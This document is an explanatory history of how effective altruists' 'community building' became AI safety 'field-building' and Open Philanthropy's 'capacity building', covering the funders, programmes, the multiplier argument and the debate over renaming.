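# From effective altruism "community building" to AI safety "field-building": a history of the terms

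## What did effective altruists mean by "community building", and where did "field-building" come from?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for ways to do the most good, and then act on them. One cause that many of them chose is AI safety, the effort to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, including causing human extinction. Since the early 2010s, effective altruists have also spent money and working time to bring in other people by recruiting, teaching and paying them. They have called this work movement building, community building, field-building and capacity building, sometimes using two of the names in one document. American foundations and charities were already using the term "field-building" by 2001, ten years before effective altruism had a name.

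### Who did the recruiting

According to the *Timeline of effective altruism*, people around two young charities voted on 5 December 2011 to name their joint umbrella organisation the "Centre for Effective Altruism". Giving What We Can asks its members to pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. 80,000 Hours, named after the rough number of working hours in a career, advises people on which careers do the most good. It publishes articles and a podcast and runs a job board. By its own count, its advisers at one time gave free one-on-one advice to around 1,000 people a year.

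The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) took on the movement's conferences, its introductory website and much of the support for local groups. Attendance at the main annual conference grew from about 75 in 2013 to 1,000 in 2016, according to *Building an Effective Altruism Community*, a profile from about 2017 on that website. Student organisers ran university groups where newcomers could hear about the ideas, discuss them and meet others who held them. The 80,000 Hours career guide *Help build the effective altruism community* recommended this work to students in particular, since they spend their days among talented people and can still change paths.

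### "Movement" and "community"

In 2014 CEA's usual word was "movement". Niel Bowerman, who worked on outreach there with the philosopher William MacAskill, wrote *Effective altruism outreach plans* before that summer. It set out a "four-stage movement-building strategy" in which a person hears of effective altruism, gets involved, trains up, and stays without burning out. Bowerman took the stages from volunteering for Barack Obama's first presidential campaign and from the UK Youth Climate Coalition. Much of the plan is a publicity campaign for a book by MacAskill, covering first-week sales and a speaking tour. Bowerman also listed ways the idea could go wrong, such as becoming "too weird", for instance through a "sole focus on existential risks from artificial intelligence" (existential risks are those of extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential). In March 2025 Bowerman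 announced that 80,000 Hours would focus more on artificial general intelligence.

The distinction between "movement" and "community" soon blurred. In *Effective Altruism Outreach needs your donations this Christmas!*, Bowerman (2014) wrote that Effective Altruism Outreach aimed to "grow and strengthen the effective altruism movement". A year later, the team told donors that it created the infrastructure "the EA community needs to be a robust, thriving social movement".

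*How valuable is movement growth?* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) modelled growth using each person's awareness (whether they had heard of the movement) and inclination (whether they liked what they had heard). Publicity raises awareness but can reduce inclination. The same model comes first in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building*, so CEA kept the theory when it changed the term. But its advice had changed a lot since the book campaign. CEA now wanted to deepen the involvement of people who were already engaged, and it was wary of mass media, which strip ideas of their nuance.

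"Community" suits that advice better than "movement", which may be why it became the usual term. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) seems never to have published a reason for preferring one to the other. *Announcing Effective Altruism Community Building Grants* (2018) comes closest. It announced a programme of grants of $5,000 to $100,000 for people organising local groups. By default, a full-time organiser would get $35,000 to live on for a year and $10,000 for the group's expenses. CEA gave three reasons for funding regular meetings in person: people learn things they did not know they needed to know, they form ties that keep them motivated, and newcomers have a way to get involved. It wanted "strong (rather than simply large) communities", and proposed to judge a group by how well its core members understood the ideas, whereas earlier assessments had used the number of people involved.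 Organisers had to follow stated principles, including commitment to others, openness and integrity.

CEA expected the grants to increase the number of talented people working on the most important problems. It said the aim was to "build the capacity" of the community, five years before Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of this work, adopted "capacity building" as a label. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support and Community-Building Grants (2019)* records a grant of $1,755,921 to CEA in September 2019, partly to fund CEA's own grants.

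The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) still uses the word "community". Its strategy for 2025–26, *Stewardship*, commits it to "stewardship of the EA community". "Movement building" survives mostly in obscure places, such as the address of *Building effective altruism*, a topic page on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, which still contains "movement-building".

### The multiplier argument

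Effective altruists defended the work, under either name, with what they call the multiplier argument. Suppose Ana has 40 working years left and does one unit of good in each year of direct work (work on a problem itself, such as research or policy). She could instead spend the first year trying to recruit Ben, who is the same age, equally able, and would otherwise do nothing for the problem.

1. If Ana does direct work throughout, the total is 40 units.
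2. If she spends the first year on Ben and succeeds, she does 39 units herself and Ben does another 39. The total is 78.
3. If she spends the first year on Ben and fails, the total is 39.

She gives up 1 unit for certain for a chance to gain 39, so the year is worth it on average if her chance of success is better than 1 in 39, or about 2.6%.

These figures are invented, and the conclusion depends on the value of the direct work Ana gives up and on her chance of changing Ben's career. If her problem is at a turning point and this year's work is worth 20 ordinary years, she needs a better than even chance of persuading Ben. Her chance of changing Ben's career should include only changes that she causes. If Ben would have made the change on his own two years later, Ana gains only 2 units instead of 39, and she again needs better than even odds.

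An early and bolder version appeared in *The haste consideration* (Wage, 2012), an essay for 80,000 Hours. Wage compared two people. One does nothing altruistic for two years and then does good for life. The other spends those two years persuading someone else to do good for life, and then does nothing more. The second person does at least as much good as the first, because Wage stipulated that the recruit is "at least as effective" as the recruiter and would otherwise have done nothing altruistic. The argument then depends on Wage's guess that most people could find and persuade such a recruit in under two years, for which Wage offered no data.

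Some evidence did exist for donations. 80,000 Hours' *Building effective altruism* reported that by 2014 the members of Giving What We Can had given more than $6 for every $1 the organisation had spent on growing its membership. This was Giving What We Can's own estimate, and it covers only donations, whose causes are easier to trace than those of career choices. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that it also had a stake in the answer, and told readers to take its profile "with a grain of salt".

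One worry is that everyone will recruit and nobody will do the direct work. Cotton-Barratt granted that movement building "cannot always be better than direct work". *Building an Effective Altruism Community* answered that the case for community building holds only at the margin. With 25 to 100 people working on it full time, one more was probably worth having, but at some point that would stop being true. The paper also raised a harder objection, that solving concrete problems may be among the best ways to attract and train people. If so, Ana's year of direct work was partly recruitment, and the comparison understates its value.

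The multiplier argument works even if Ben doesn't become an effective altruist. 80,000 Hours said that a person can get a multiplier by mobilising others to work on climate change, nuclear war or risks from AI. The separate reason for building a general community was flexibility, since nobody knew which problem would turn out to matter most, and people committed to doing the most good would switch when the answer changed. That reason is weaker for someone confident that AI is the most pressing problem, who can accept the whole multiplier argument and recruit only for AI safety.

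### "Field-building" in the foundations

Foundations that spoke of "field-building" pictured the work differently. In *Ideas in Philanthropic Field Building*, Hirschhorn and Gilmore (2004) advised programme officers, the foundation staff who develop grant programmes, on spotting ideas that could change a whole area of practice. They argued that hospice care, one of their examples, spread partly because it joined a moral idea (death with dignity) to a practice (pain management) and to a new role for the carer as partner to the dying.

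Five years later, the James Irvine Foundation in California asked the Bridgespan Group, a nonprofit consultancy, for a way to assess a field's strengths and needs. The result, *The Strong Field Framework* (2009), defines a field as a community of organisations and individuals who work towards a common goal using common approaches, and identifies five components of a field.

| Component | What a strong field has |
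|---|---|
| Shared identity | A common purpose and a set of core values |
| Standards of practice | Codified methods, model programmes, respected training and credentials |
| Knowledge base | Evidence that the practice works, researchers who study it, channels for sharing results |
| Leadership and grassroots support | Influential leaders, exemplary organisations, a broad base of supporters |
| Funding and supporting policy | Organised public and private money, and policies that favour the practice |

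Not every field needs all of this. Conflict resolution, which the Hewlett Foundation funded for more than two decades, managed without a broad base of support. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation funded research, policy work, prevention, advocacy and leadership training together in its work against tobacco. In most of these examples, the practitioners already exist, and the funder helps them work better and together. Ana's problem, how to get one more able person to change careers, hardly comes up. The foundations' sense of "field-building" is still in use. Bridgespan (2026) used a framework with six observable characteristics to advise on evaluating such efforts.

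Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, which Luke Muehlhauser published in April 2017, linked the philanthropic term "field-building" to AI risk. Muehlhauser looked for cases of "philanthropic field-building" and chose them partly because they resembled research on risks from advanced AI as it stood in mid-2016. Muehlhauser (2017), in *New Report on Early Field Growth*, listed eight: bioethics, cryonics, molecular nanotechnology, neoliberalism, the conservative legal movement, American geriatrics, environmentalism and animal advocacy. His main finding was that funders have tried most of the obvious methods and that those methods often work.

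Bioethics is the case he studied most closely. American doctors had long been the authorities on medical ethics, but when heart transplants and research scandals raised new questions from the 1960s on, the profession mostly did not want to spend time on them, while theologians and philosophers did. Foundations funded places for them to work. Rockefeller money helped to start the Hastings Center, which ran workshops, brought in visiting scholars and founded what became the leading journal. The Kennedy Foundation paid for the Kennedy Institute of Ethics in 1971, and within three years the institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Bioethicists were therefore available when government commissions and courts needed experts in the 1970s and 1980s.

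Bioethicists also took over the teaching of medical ethics. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in the subject. By 1984, 84% of schools did, and bioethicists had written the textbooks.

Muehlhauser estimated that the funders spent $10–20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s, and he thought they had probably played a major role. He also thought they "got lucky", and he warned that his account, drawn from a few published histories, might be substantially wrong. According to one of those histories, European medicine faced the same new technologies, but its medical societies kept their authority over ethics, and bioethicists there remained second-tier figures. So the opening that American doctors left may have mattered more than the grants that helped others fill it.

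Advocates of cryonics and nanotechnology, by contrast, courted the public before they had done much technical work and disparaged scientists in neighboring disciplines. Muehlhauser suspected that the resulting hostility stunted both fields.

### A community and a field

Muehlhauser used "field" for both research and advocacy, but he associated workshops, fellowships, courses and professorships with building a research field, and student clubs, local gatherings and popular media with building an advocacy community. The Irvine definition blurs the distinction further by defining a field as a kind of community with core values. Effective altruists have also blurred it. In a version from November 2025 or later, the 80,000 Hours guide that once told readers to "help build the effective altruism community" is titled *Effective altruism fieldbuilding*, though its text has barely changed.

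A community can still be usefully distinguished from a field, because its members are held together by shared values and personal ties, while people in a field need only share a subject. The first bioethicists tended to be religious and cautious about new medicine, and many of their successors are outright utilitarians, but they all belong to the same field. CEA, by contrast, asked the organisers it paid to follow a list of principles, but left open which problem their members should work on. An effective altruist who switches from working on malaria to AI safety changes fields but stays in the same community. A machine-learning researcher who takes up AI safety without having heard of effective altruism joins the field but not the community.

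## How did "field-building" become the AI safety word, and which programmes did it cover?

Open Philanthropy was funding research on AI risk by August 2015, when it announced $1,186,000 for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had invited researchers to apply for grants. *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), published by GiveWell, the charity evaluator that then housed Open Philanthropy, lists two benefits, the research itself and the less tangible value of supporting the "first formal RFP [request for proposals] in this field".

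The following year Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, wanted more people with technical backgrounds to think about AI risk. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he called this work "pipeline building", meaning programmes such as fellowships that would produce people who knew both machine learning and its dangers. He thought a larger field might prove useful even if the early research did not. His staff were already looking for past cases in which philanthropists had helped technical fields grow, and Muehlhauser's case studies followed a year later.

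Most of the organisations working on AI risk had ties to effective altruism, and few of their staff had much experience of mainstream AI research. Karnofsky wanted leading AI researchers to play a major part, and he worried that publicity about the risks would make them hostile, so his staff asked for 35 conversations with them and got 25. The staff met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, although a few prominent researchers they suspected of being sceptical declined to speak.

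### "Field building" as a strategy

By 2017 Open Philanthropy was using the term for its whole approach to AI. In the talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017), the programme officer in charge of the area, told effective altruists that the plan was "field building".

Dewey asked his audience to imagine two worlds in which AI changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In the first, the change comes as something of a surprise, and few people have spent their careers thinking about its long-term consequences. In the second, there have been such people for a while, in lively fields where they criticise each other's work. Dewey thought a good outcome was much more likely in the second world, so Open Philanthropy would try to make these fields larger and better.

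Dewey also had a practical reason, which was that a funder can track whether a field is growing but can't rerun history to find out which grants improved the future. He admitted that growth might be the wrong thing to aim for, and said only that it "at least gives us something to measure". A count of researchers doesn't measure whether their research makes AI safer, so its usefulness depends on the assumption behind the strategy.

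He spoke of "fields" because he had two in mind. He was much more confident about the one studying misalignment, the risk that AI systems will not reliably do what their operators want. That work already fit naturally into university machine learning departments. A research field there needs professors who can take students, students who want to work on the problems, and workshops where they can meet, and each is hard to get without the others. Funding could help, and Open Philanthropy made large grants to groups around Stuart Russell at Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, held a workshop, and was preparing a fellowship for PhD students.

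The other field was to study what governments and companies should do as AI advances. It required knowledge of geopolitics, technology policy and machine learning, and Dewey knew of no academic discipline whose members already had all three. "We're not really sure how to build this field," he said. Grants in this field were scattered and experimental.

Dewey argued that field-building was among the best options even on a short timescale, because PhD students already have many of the skills and can start on the new problems at once. Timing was a concern because fields can take decades to grow, and he put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at more than 10%. His argument works for machine learning but is less help with the strategy field, where he did not know where to find the students.

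Within a year the term also appeared on LessWrong, a forum where people interested in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend) publish much of their work. *Field-Building and Deep Models* (Pace, 2018) is a dialogue about how fast the field should grow. One character, albert, wants to grow "the field of alignment" quickly, and worries that people concerned with existential risk hire too many people like themselves. Another, ben, wants to grow "the AI safety community" slowly, so that newcomers absorb what others have already learned.

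ben compares alignment research to a startup, whose founders make thousands of decisions from a detailed picture of their product that outsiders don't share. A co-founder without that picture can sink the company. albert answers that some excellent thinkers will work out the key points for themselves, and gives Russell as an example. They end up agreeing on one thing, events where academics and alignment researchers can compare their pictures of the problem, though ben expects to disagree about the details.

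One commenter thought the real question was how much everyone must understand before they start, and whether reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* is enough or they must have absorbed a whole way of thinking about security. If ben is right, people in this field need to share much more than a subject, and his field looks rather like a community. Another commenter pointed out that even if Russell had fully understood the other researchers' assumptions and still disagreed, nobody would know, because he had not written out his own in detail.

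Grantmakers went on using the term mostly for research and careers, much as Dewey had in 2017. In Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, written no earlier than 2020, "broad field-building activities" include scholarships and career advice. EA Funds' *May 2021* report on its Long-Term Future Fund describes a grant of up to $200,000 for students and computing at David Krueger's new AI safety lab in Cambridge. The fund's managers expected "highly positive field-building effects" because the lab would attract junior researchers and might change the minds of senior ones.

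### 2022

In 2022 people began to treat field-building as a job that somebody could apply for. Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford who had been interviewing AI researchers about safety, noticed that effective altruists who wanted to do safety research could choose among several programmes with mentors and funding, while those who wanted to do field-building had nothing similar and had to invent their own projects and find collaborators. *Announcing the AI Safety Field Building Hub* (Gates, 2022), published on 28 July, offered them projects, a mentor and pay of roughly $60,000 to $80,000 a year, usually for an initial two months.

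The Hub aimed its projects at working researchers in universities and companies. Gates thought that these researchers were neglected compared with students, and that clumsy outreach could do more harm with them. Applicants had to have read the main texts of the AGI Safety Fundamentals course, or have a plan to read them. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly anything a person can.) Shared reading is a modest version of the common ground that ben wanted.

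The FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, funded the Hub. The exchange collapsed in November 2022, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, and Gates stopped hiring on 12 November. The Hub had closed by February 2023, when Gates's *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub* looked back on "an exciting six months".

On 11 September 2022, between the Hub's launch and the crash, a writer called Akash published a list of 11 projects. Akash, in *AI safety field-building projects I'd like to see*, assumed that one of the best ways to make progress was to get talented people into technical research, and then stretched the term a long way. The list includes

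- a worldwide search for talented researchers,
- a training programme with workshops and mentors,
- prize contests built on pieces of the alignment problem,
- a research group to find out whether outreach in China would be wise, and
- a service to find therapists, assistants and nutritionists for the most important people in the field.

Dewey's professors and PhD students are only a small part of this. Several of the projects are specifically for effective altruists, such as an "EA Academy" to turn promising beginners into ambitious generalists. Akash called the projects "field-building" but usually called the skill they required "community-building", and advised readers to consult "community-builders" before trying anything big.

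A commenter raised a shortage of mentors as a problem. An organiser of one training programme had told them that a rival version at MIT would either fail or put an end to the original, because only about 15 people could do the mentoring. If that was right, a recruiter who brought in another hundred applicants would mostly have added to the number of people waiting for a mentor.

Not everyone had settled on "field-building". Open Philanthropy, which had helped to introduce the term, described its $203,959 grant to a new organisation called the AI Safety Hub (unrelated to Gates's) as support for "movement building in the AI safety field". Peter Slattery began a series of posts on "AI safety movement building" in November 2022. In December, Ryan Kidd's *Probably good projects for the AI safety ecosystem* (2022) discussed building a research "ecosystem" in London. "Movement" had acquired bad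 associations by May 2023, when Kidd wrote a post on how his programme dealt with concerns about "mass movement building".

### Two definitions

Both forums where these people wrote have a tag that readers attach to posts on the subject. LessWrong's *AI Alignment Fieldbuilding* tag, last edited on 15 June 2022, defines the term as "the effort to improve the alignment ecosystem". The priorities it lists include telling people why AI risk matters, connecting them with ideas and resources, teaching them the existing research and how to add to it, supporting those who contribute, and improving the systems that fund them. This definition covers work that involves no recruitment, such as making grant applications quicker to process.

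The other tag is the EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety*, last edited on 28 October 2022. It covers "interventions aimed at growing, shaping or otherwise improving AI safety as an intellectual community". The Forum defines *Building effective altruism* in almost the same words, but with "effective altruism" in place of "AI safety" and "practical and intellectual community" in place of "intellectual community". The AI safety tag lists "building effective altruism" as a related entry, and its web address still contains "ai-safety-field-building", the shorter phrase that most people use.

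The EA Forum also has a general entry, *Field building*, that isn't about AI. It defines the term as influencing fields of research or advocacy, or developing new ones, by creating organisations or funding people. An editor called MichaelA widened the definition to include advocacy and work outside universities, explaining that Open Philanthropy's case studies seemed to use the term that way. This is direct evidence that effective altruists took at least part of the meaning from Muehlhauser. But the entry's examples include the movement's own conference, Effective Altruism Global. The Forum therefore had one definition of "field-building" that came from philanthropy and another that closely matched the one for community building.

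The tags are a poor guide to when people started using the term, because readers also attach them to old posts. For example, a 2017 post by Carrick Flynn on careers in AI policy carries the EA Forum's tag, but its title uses the words "careers" and "strategy" rather than "field-building". The edit dates show only that both definitions existed by autumn 2022.

### The programmes and their names

Participants saw the programmes Gates mentioned as research programmes, but their organisers saw them as field-building, which is how Akash classed them. Many had names that referred to a university, existential risk or AGI, and some of those words later disappeared from the names. Each date below is the date of a document that uses the name.

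| Programme | Names, in order |
|---|---|
| Alignment research under a mentor | ML Alignment Theory Program (December 2021); SERI MATS (July 2022); MATS (May 2023) |
| Reading course on AI safety | AGI Safety Fundamentals (August 2022); AI Alignment Course (June 2024) |
| Summer research fellowship in Cambridge | CERI (July 2022); later ERA |

LessWrong readers first heard of SERI MATS in December 2021, as a theory programme "under Evan Hubinger", an alignment researcher. The prefix, which was added later, stands for the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. A year after that first mention, Kidd used both "SERI MATS" and plain "MATS" in one post, and by 2023 the short form was the usual one. It dropped the references to Stanford and existential risk, although few outsiders probably knew what the initials meant.

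AGI Safety Fundamentals began at EA Cambridge, a local effective altruism group, and passed to BlueDot Impact. This removed "EA" from the organiser's name. The course also dropped "AGI" from its own name, but later, or at least more slowly. Posts on the EA Forum still used the full old name in May 2023, while a LessWrong post from June 2024 referred to the "2022 AI Alignment Course".

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had no such words to remove. It named its courses, Intro to ML Safety and ML Safety Scholars, after machine learning, the field it hoped to recruit from. New student groups also took their names from the subject. The Harvard AI Safety Team announced itself in June 2022, Stanford AI Alignment published its plans in July, and an Oxford group described its first lessons in September. One exception was a PhD and postdoctoral fellowship named after Vitalik Buterin, a founder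 of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which was inviting applications in "AI existential safety" in October 2022.

Smaller programmes also paired students with mentors. The AI Safety Hub ran Safety Labs, which found mentors for students researching safety questions. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Hub Safety Labs* records a grant of £37,359 for the programme. At Berkeley, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) was running by spring 2023.

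By then organisers were under some pressure to show results. On 10 July 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a model of the impact of "AI safety field-building programs", along with two cost-effectiveness studies, one of student programmes and one of programmes for professionals. The titles of both studies end in "for AI safety research", so these programmes were supposed to produce research. The title of the post on the 2022 alignment course instead reported that the share of people working on AI safety had gone from 5% to 37%.

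That is a large rise, but people who sign up for a course on AI safety are often already entering the field, and the organisers, like Ana with Ben, can claim credit only for the changes they caused. Separating the effect of a course from the keenness of its students would require comparing them with similar people who did not take it. In the title of a September 2026 EA Forum post, Laura Thomas-Walters wrote that nobody had run the study that would tell us whether talent programmes in AI safety work. The field had clearly grown in the nine years since Dewey chose field growth because a funder could measure it, but people still disagreed about what had caused the growth.

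### Usage in 2026

The term is still current. 80,000 Hours published a piece called "Building the Field of AI Safety" in April 2026, and LessWrong's definition had not changed by October. People have also begun to use the term for specialties within AI safety. *Ten AI safety projects I'd like people to work on*, a list by a grantmaker, begins with "AI security field-building", a programme to teach experienced security engineers about the problems of protecting AI systems.

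Some field-builders have also started to describe their work in the language of recruitment and human resources. Agustín Covarrubias introduced Kairos, which took over SPAR, on the EA Forum in October 2024 as "a new AI safety fieldbuilding organization". When Kairos raised $50 million in September 2026, he wrote that the money was for "talent infrastructure". Other posts from that summer discuss "mid-career on-ramps" and a "generalist gap". Posts in a series that began in January 2025 as *The Field Building Blog* were numbered with the prefix "FBB" up to the thirteenth, in early January 2026, and the fourteenth was labelled "BC".

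MATS now offers field-building as a subject. In 2022 Gates had complained that a would-be researcher could apply to SERI MATS while a would-be field-builder had nowhere to apply. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, as it stood in November 2026, describes a placement with the grantmakers at Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025). All four mentors' entries list "Founding and Field-Building" as an area of work, while only two list "Interpretability", the study of what goes on inside AI models. Fellows help to investigate grants, look for neglected projects, and try to persuade people to take them on or to found new organisations.

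## Why did Open Philanthropy change "community growth" to "capacity building"?

One team at Open Philanthropy funded general work on building effective altruism, as well as courses and student groups on AI safety. In 2022 its name mentioned effective altruism and longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority, but not AI safety. In 2023 the team became "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". (A global catastrophic risk could severely harm people all over the world. An engineered pandemic is one example.) Staff publicly explained why the new name left out "longtermism", but said much less about why "community growth" had become "capacity building".

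### The names and their dates

Claire Zabel took over this grantmaking in early 2019, and three colleagues had joined her by 2021. In March 2022 she reported on their work in *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* (Zabel, 2022). The team's goal was to find and support people who could work on longtermist priorities, such as reducing existential risk.

Her colleagues used other terms for the same programme. In a 2022 job advert for a separate new programme, Open Philanthropy called Zabel's programme "effective altruism community growth" and described it as "focused on community building". In August that year, one of her team, Rose (2022), in *[AMA] Open Philanthropy is still seeking proposals for outreach and community-building projects*, wrote that he worked on "Longtermist Effective Altruism Community Growth". Nobody seems to have thought these terms meant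 different things.

The new programme supported effective altruists who wanted to improve the lives of people and animals today. *Incoming Program Officer for Effective Altruism Community Growth (Global Health and Wellbeing)* (Robinson, 2022) announced in July that James Snowden would run it.

Zabel's team probably changed its name in the summer of 2023. Zabel still called it "Longtermist EA Community Growth" in an essay published on 2 June, and Open Philanthropy (2023) called it "GCR Capacity Building" in a hiring announcement on 29 September, with the former name in a footnote. The change could have come before June, because Zabel had written most of the essay a year earlier and may not have updated the team's name. The larger division that the team belonged to also changed its name, from "Longtermism" to "Global Catastrophic Risks".

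In the table below, each date is that of a document that uses the name.

| Programme | Names, in order |
|---|---|
| Recruitment for longtermist causes | Longtermist EA Movement-Building (March 2022); Longtermist Effective Altruism Community Growth (August 2022); Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building (September 2023) |
| Recruitment and fundraising for global health and wellbeing | Effective Altruism Community Growth (Global Health and Wellbeing) (July 2022); Effective Giving & Careers (March 2025) |
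| AI | Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence (2016); Navigating Transformative AI (October 2025) |

Zabel's programme grew quickly under its old names. The team committed about $17 million in 2019, $26 million in 2020 and $60 million in 2021, and Zabel reported it had already passed $65 million by March 2022. Open Philanthropy later put the 2022 total at over $100 million, across hundreds of grants. Zabel warned that such totals can mislead. She thought the best tenth of the grants did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the worst tenth, and that capable longtermists' time had become scarcer than money.

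She also listed projects on which she could imagine spending tens of millions of dollars more. One was "AI Safety-focused meta work", which means helping other people to work on AI safety. Her examples were the AGI Safety Fundamentals course and AI safety groups at universities. So the team was planning to recruit specifically for AI safety more than a year before it removed "effective altruism" from its name.

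### The public explanation

In October 2023 six members of staff answered questions on the EA Forum about the new jobs, in *AMA* (Cotra, Hazell and colleagues, 2023). Tom Barnes, a Forum user, asked why "longtermism" had become "GCRs" (global catastrophic risks) and how this would change the strategy. Ajeya Cotra, who led the grantmaking on technical AI safety, replied that people don't need to be longtermists to work on risks from AI or biology. Staff had chosen the new name from a few options after a survey. Cotra said the change was not a sharp break from how they had been working, and she didn't think it implied any specific changes of strategy. Muehlhauser added that "global catastrophic risks" had been the original name for this part of Open Philanthropy, and pointed to posts from 2015 and 2018.

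Barnes had asked only about longtermism, so this leaves the other half of the change unexplained. The global health programme also lost "effective altruism" from its name, although it had never been longtermist, so Open Philanthropy seems to have had a reason for removing the movement's name that was unrelated to longtermism. The programme's new name describes its grants more literally. Of the $28 million it had committed by March 2025, about 71% went to organisations that raise money for effective charities and about 13% to career support, according to Basnak and Snowden's *Updates on Open Philanthropy's Effective Giving & Careers Program* (2025).

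The clearest definition of "capacity building" is in Open Philanthropy's 2024 request for proposals, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, which explains the term as "building society's capacity" to navigate these risks. (Transformative AI is AI that changes civilisation at least as much as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution did.) Capacity in this sense belongs to society, whereas "community growth" had referred to the growth of one movement.

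The stated goal changed in the same direction. In the 2022 job advertisement, community building meant increasing the number of people "working to do as much good as possible". By spring 2024, Open Philanthropy's main page for the programme, *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building*, gave the goal as increasing the number "who aim to prevent catastrophic events". A virologist who worries about pandemics but has no interest in comparing charities fits the second description much better than the first.

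The new name also covered more than one kind of work. In the September 2023 announcement, Open Philanthropy said it wanted grantmakers for "EA community building, AI safety field building, and EA university groups". The full job descriptions list what looks like the second of these posts as "AI Safety Capacity-Building". Staff used "capacity building" both as an umbrella term for community building and field-building and, when the subject was AI safety, as another word for field-building.

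### Zabel's argument

The June 2023 essay *EA and Longtermism* (Zabel, 2023) makes the fullest case for moving away from the old language. Zabel first wrote it in July 2022 as a memo for retreat attendees. She called it a hypothesis and "not an official Open Phil position", so it is evidence of what she thought as head of the team, but only indirect evidence of why the organisation changed the name.

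Zabel was writing for effective altruists who had first accepted general principles about doing good and only later decided to work on existential risks such as AI or engineered pandemics. In between, many had been persuaded that the far future matters enormously. They tended to lead the people they recruited through the same steps.

She thought most of it was now unnecessary. If an existential catastrophe is plausible and may come soon, you and the people you love might die in it, and that is reason enough to try to prevent it. Effective altruism and longtermism were therefore not a "crux", a belief on which the conclusion depends. She asked her readers to imagine waking up with no memory of the movement and then hearing the arguments about imminent risk. They would probably try to convince people that the danger was real, and would be unlikely to invent a philosophy of doing good and teach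 that first.

The long route had made more sense ten years earlier, when these risks seemed further off and people were more likely to need an interest in the distant future to prioritize them. Since then, AI had advanced quickly and publicly, and by 2023 Zabel considered this the most important change. More credible people were arguing for concern about AI. COVID-19 had made man-made pandemics easier to imagine, and many respected institutions had handled it worse than people expected.

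Zabel also thought the old approach had drawbacks. Some able people find effective altruism too philosophical or too utilitarian, and might seem to agree but then do something else. Others join expecting an accessible way to be a good person and are disappointed to find something elitist. Effective altruists who work on global health or animal welfare complained that the focus on existential risk was hurting their reputations. People with no interest in effective altruism produce much of the value in those two causes, and she saw no reason for existential risk to be different.

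She proposed a "medium-sized reallocation" of effort for a few years towards courses, events and organisations about existential risk or AI safety, but she wanted the movement's own recruiting to stay strong.

She thought the strongest objection was that she knew relatively few people working full-time on these risks who had come in through the existential-risk argument alone, although this was less true in 2023 than a year earlier. A surprisingly large share had come from effective altruism, even allowing for how much of the recruiting had gone through it. This is evidence against her view, but it is hard to weigh because nobody had put comparable effort into recruiting people through the existential-risk argument alone, which is partly why she asked for experiments.

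Another objection was that "existential risk" is an awkward category, and that recruiters should recruit directly for AI safety or biosecurity. Zabel agreed that they should do some of this, but still wanted a broader label for introducing the background ideas. She also accepted that preventing catastrophe might not always be the way to do the most good. For example, the wellbeing of digital minds might matter more than reducing the risk of misaligned AI, and the two aims might conflict. Someone who had joined only to prevent a catastrophe would then be less helpful.

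In a related comment, OllieBase asked what would have happened if effective altruists in the early 2010s had stopped explaining their principles and just told people to give to effective charities. They might have taken much longer to notice the risks from AI. Another commenter, Jelle Donders, argued that an effective altruist will take existential risk seriously for as long as it is a top priority, but that "you can't flip this". This is the old argument for a flexible community, and it is stronger the more likely the priorities are to change again. Zabel thought the case for a strong focus on existential risk would probably continue to seem plausible.

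### Honesty

A month after putting his question to Open Philanthropy, Barnes published an objection on the EA Forum, *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift*. He guessed that public relations concerns had driven the change "almost entirely". He said he was pretty uncertain, and he accepted that the new language would probably bring in more people and money.

His first worry was that the new term loses distinctions that longtermists care about. "Global catastrophe" covers both a disaster that kills 99% of people, after which the survivors rebuild, and one that kills everyone and leaves humanity no future. He also doubted that preventing catastrophes is the best way to help people and animals alive today. If it isn't, the case for working on them depends on longtermism after all. People who had learned to compare causes impartially would switch to another cause if they decided longtermism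 was false, but people recruited directly into catastrophic risk probably wouldn't.

Barnes also thought it "somewhat deceptive" to change the message for marketing reasons while the motive stayed the same. Zabel had appealed to honesty too, but in support of the change. She felt it was "a bit dicey" to introduce people to effective altruism first while expecting them to end up somewhere more specific.

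Both worries can apply to the same recruiter. Suppose Ana, from the multiplier argument, is a longtermist who wants Ben to work on AI safety. Zabel's worry applies if Ana invites him to a course on doing good and gradually steers him towards AI, because she is hiding where she hopes he will end up. Barnes's worry applies if she tells him that AI might kill his family when her own reason is concern for people who might live in the distant future, because she is hiding why she wants him to work on it. She can avoid both by telling him what she hopes he will work on and why, whatever the course is called.

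Replying to Barnes's post, Zabel agreed that some of the downsides were serious but said that this "isn't mostly a PR thing for me". She had shared a draft of her essay in the summer of 2022. She said that people doing outreach were often already trying to interest others in catastrophic risks or AI, but were using less accurate words out of habit. She had also come to favour "GCR" more strongly because she increasingly believed that powerful AI might come soon.

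Zabel wrote the draft before FTX collapsed in November 2022, so her argument can't have begun as a response to that scandal. The date is weaker evidence about the decision to rename the team, which came after the collapse and involved other people. Zabel also considered reputation, since the published essay includes a remark that the "PR gap" between effective altruism and existential risk had narrowed or perhaps vanished.

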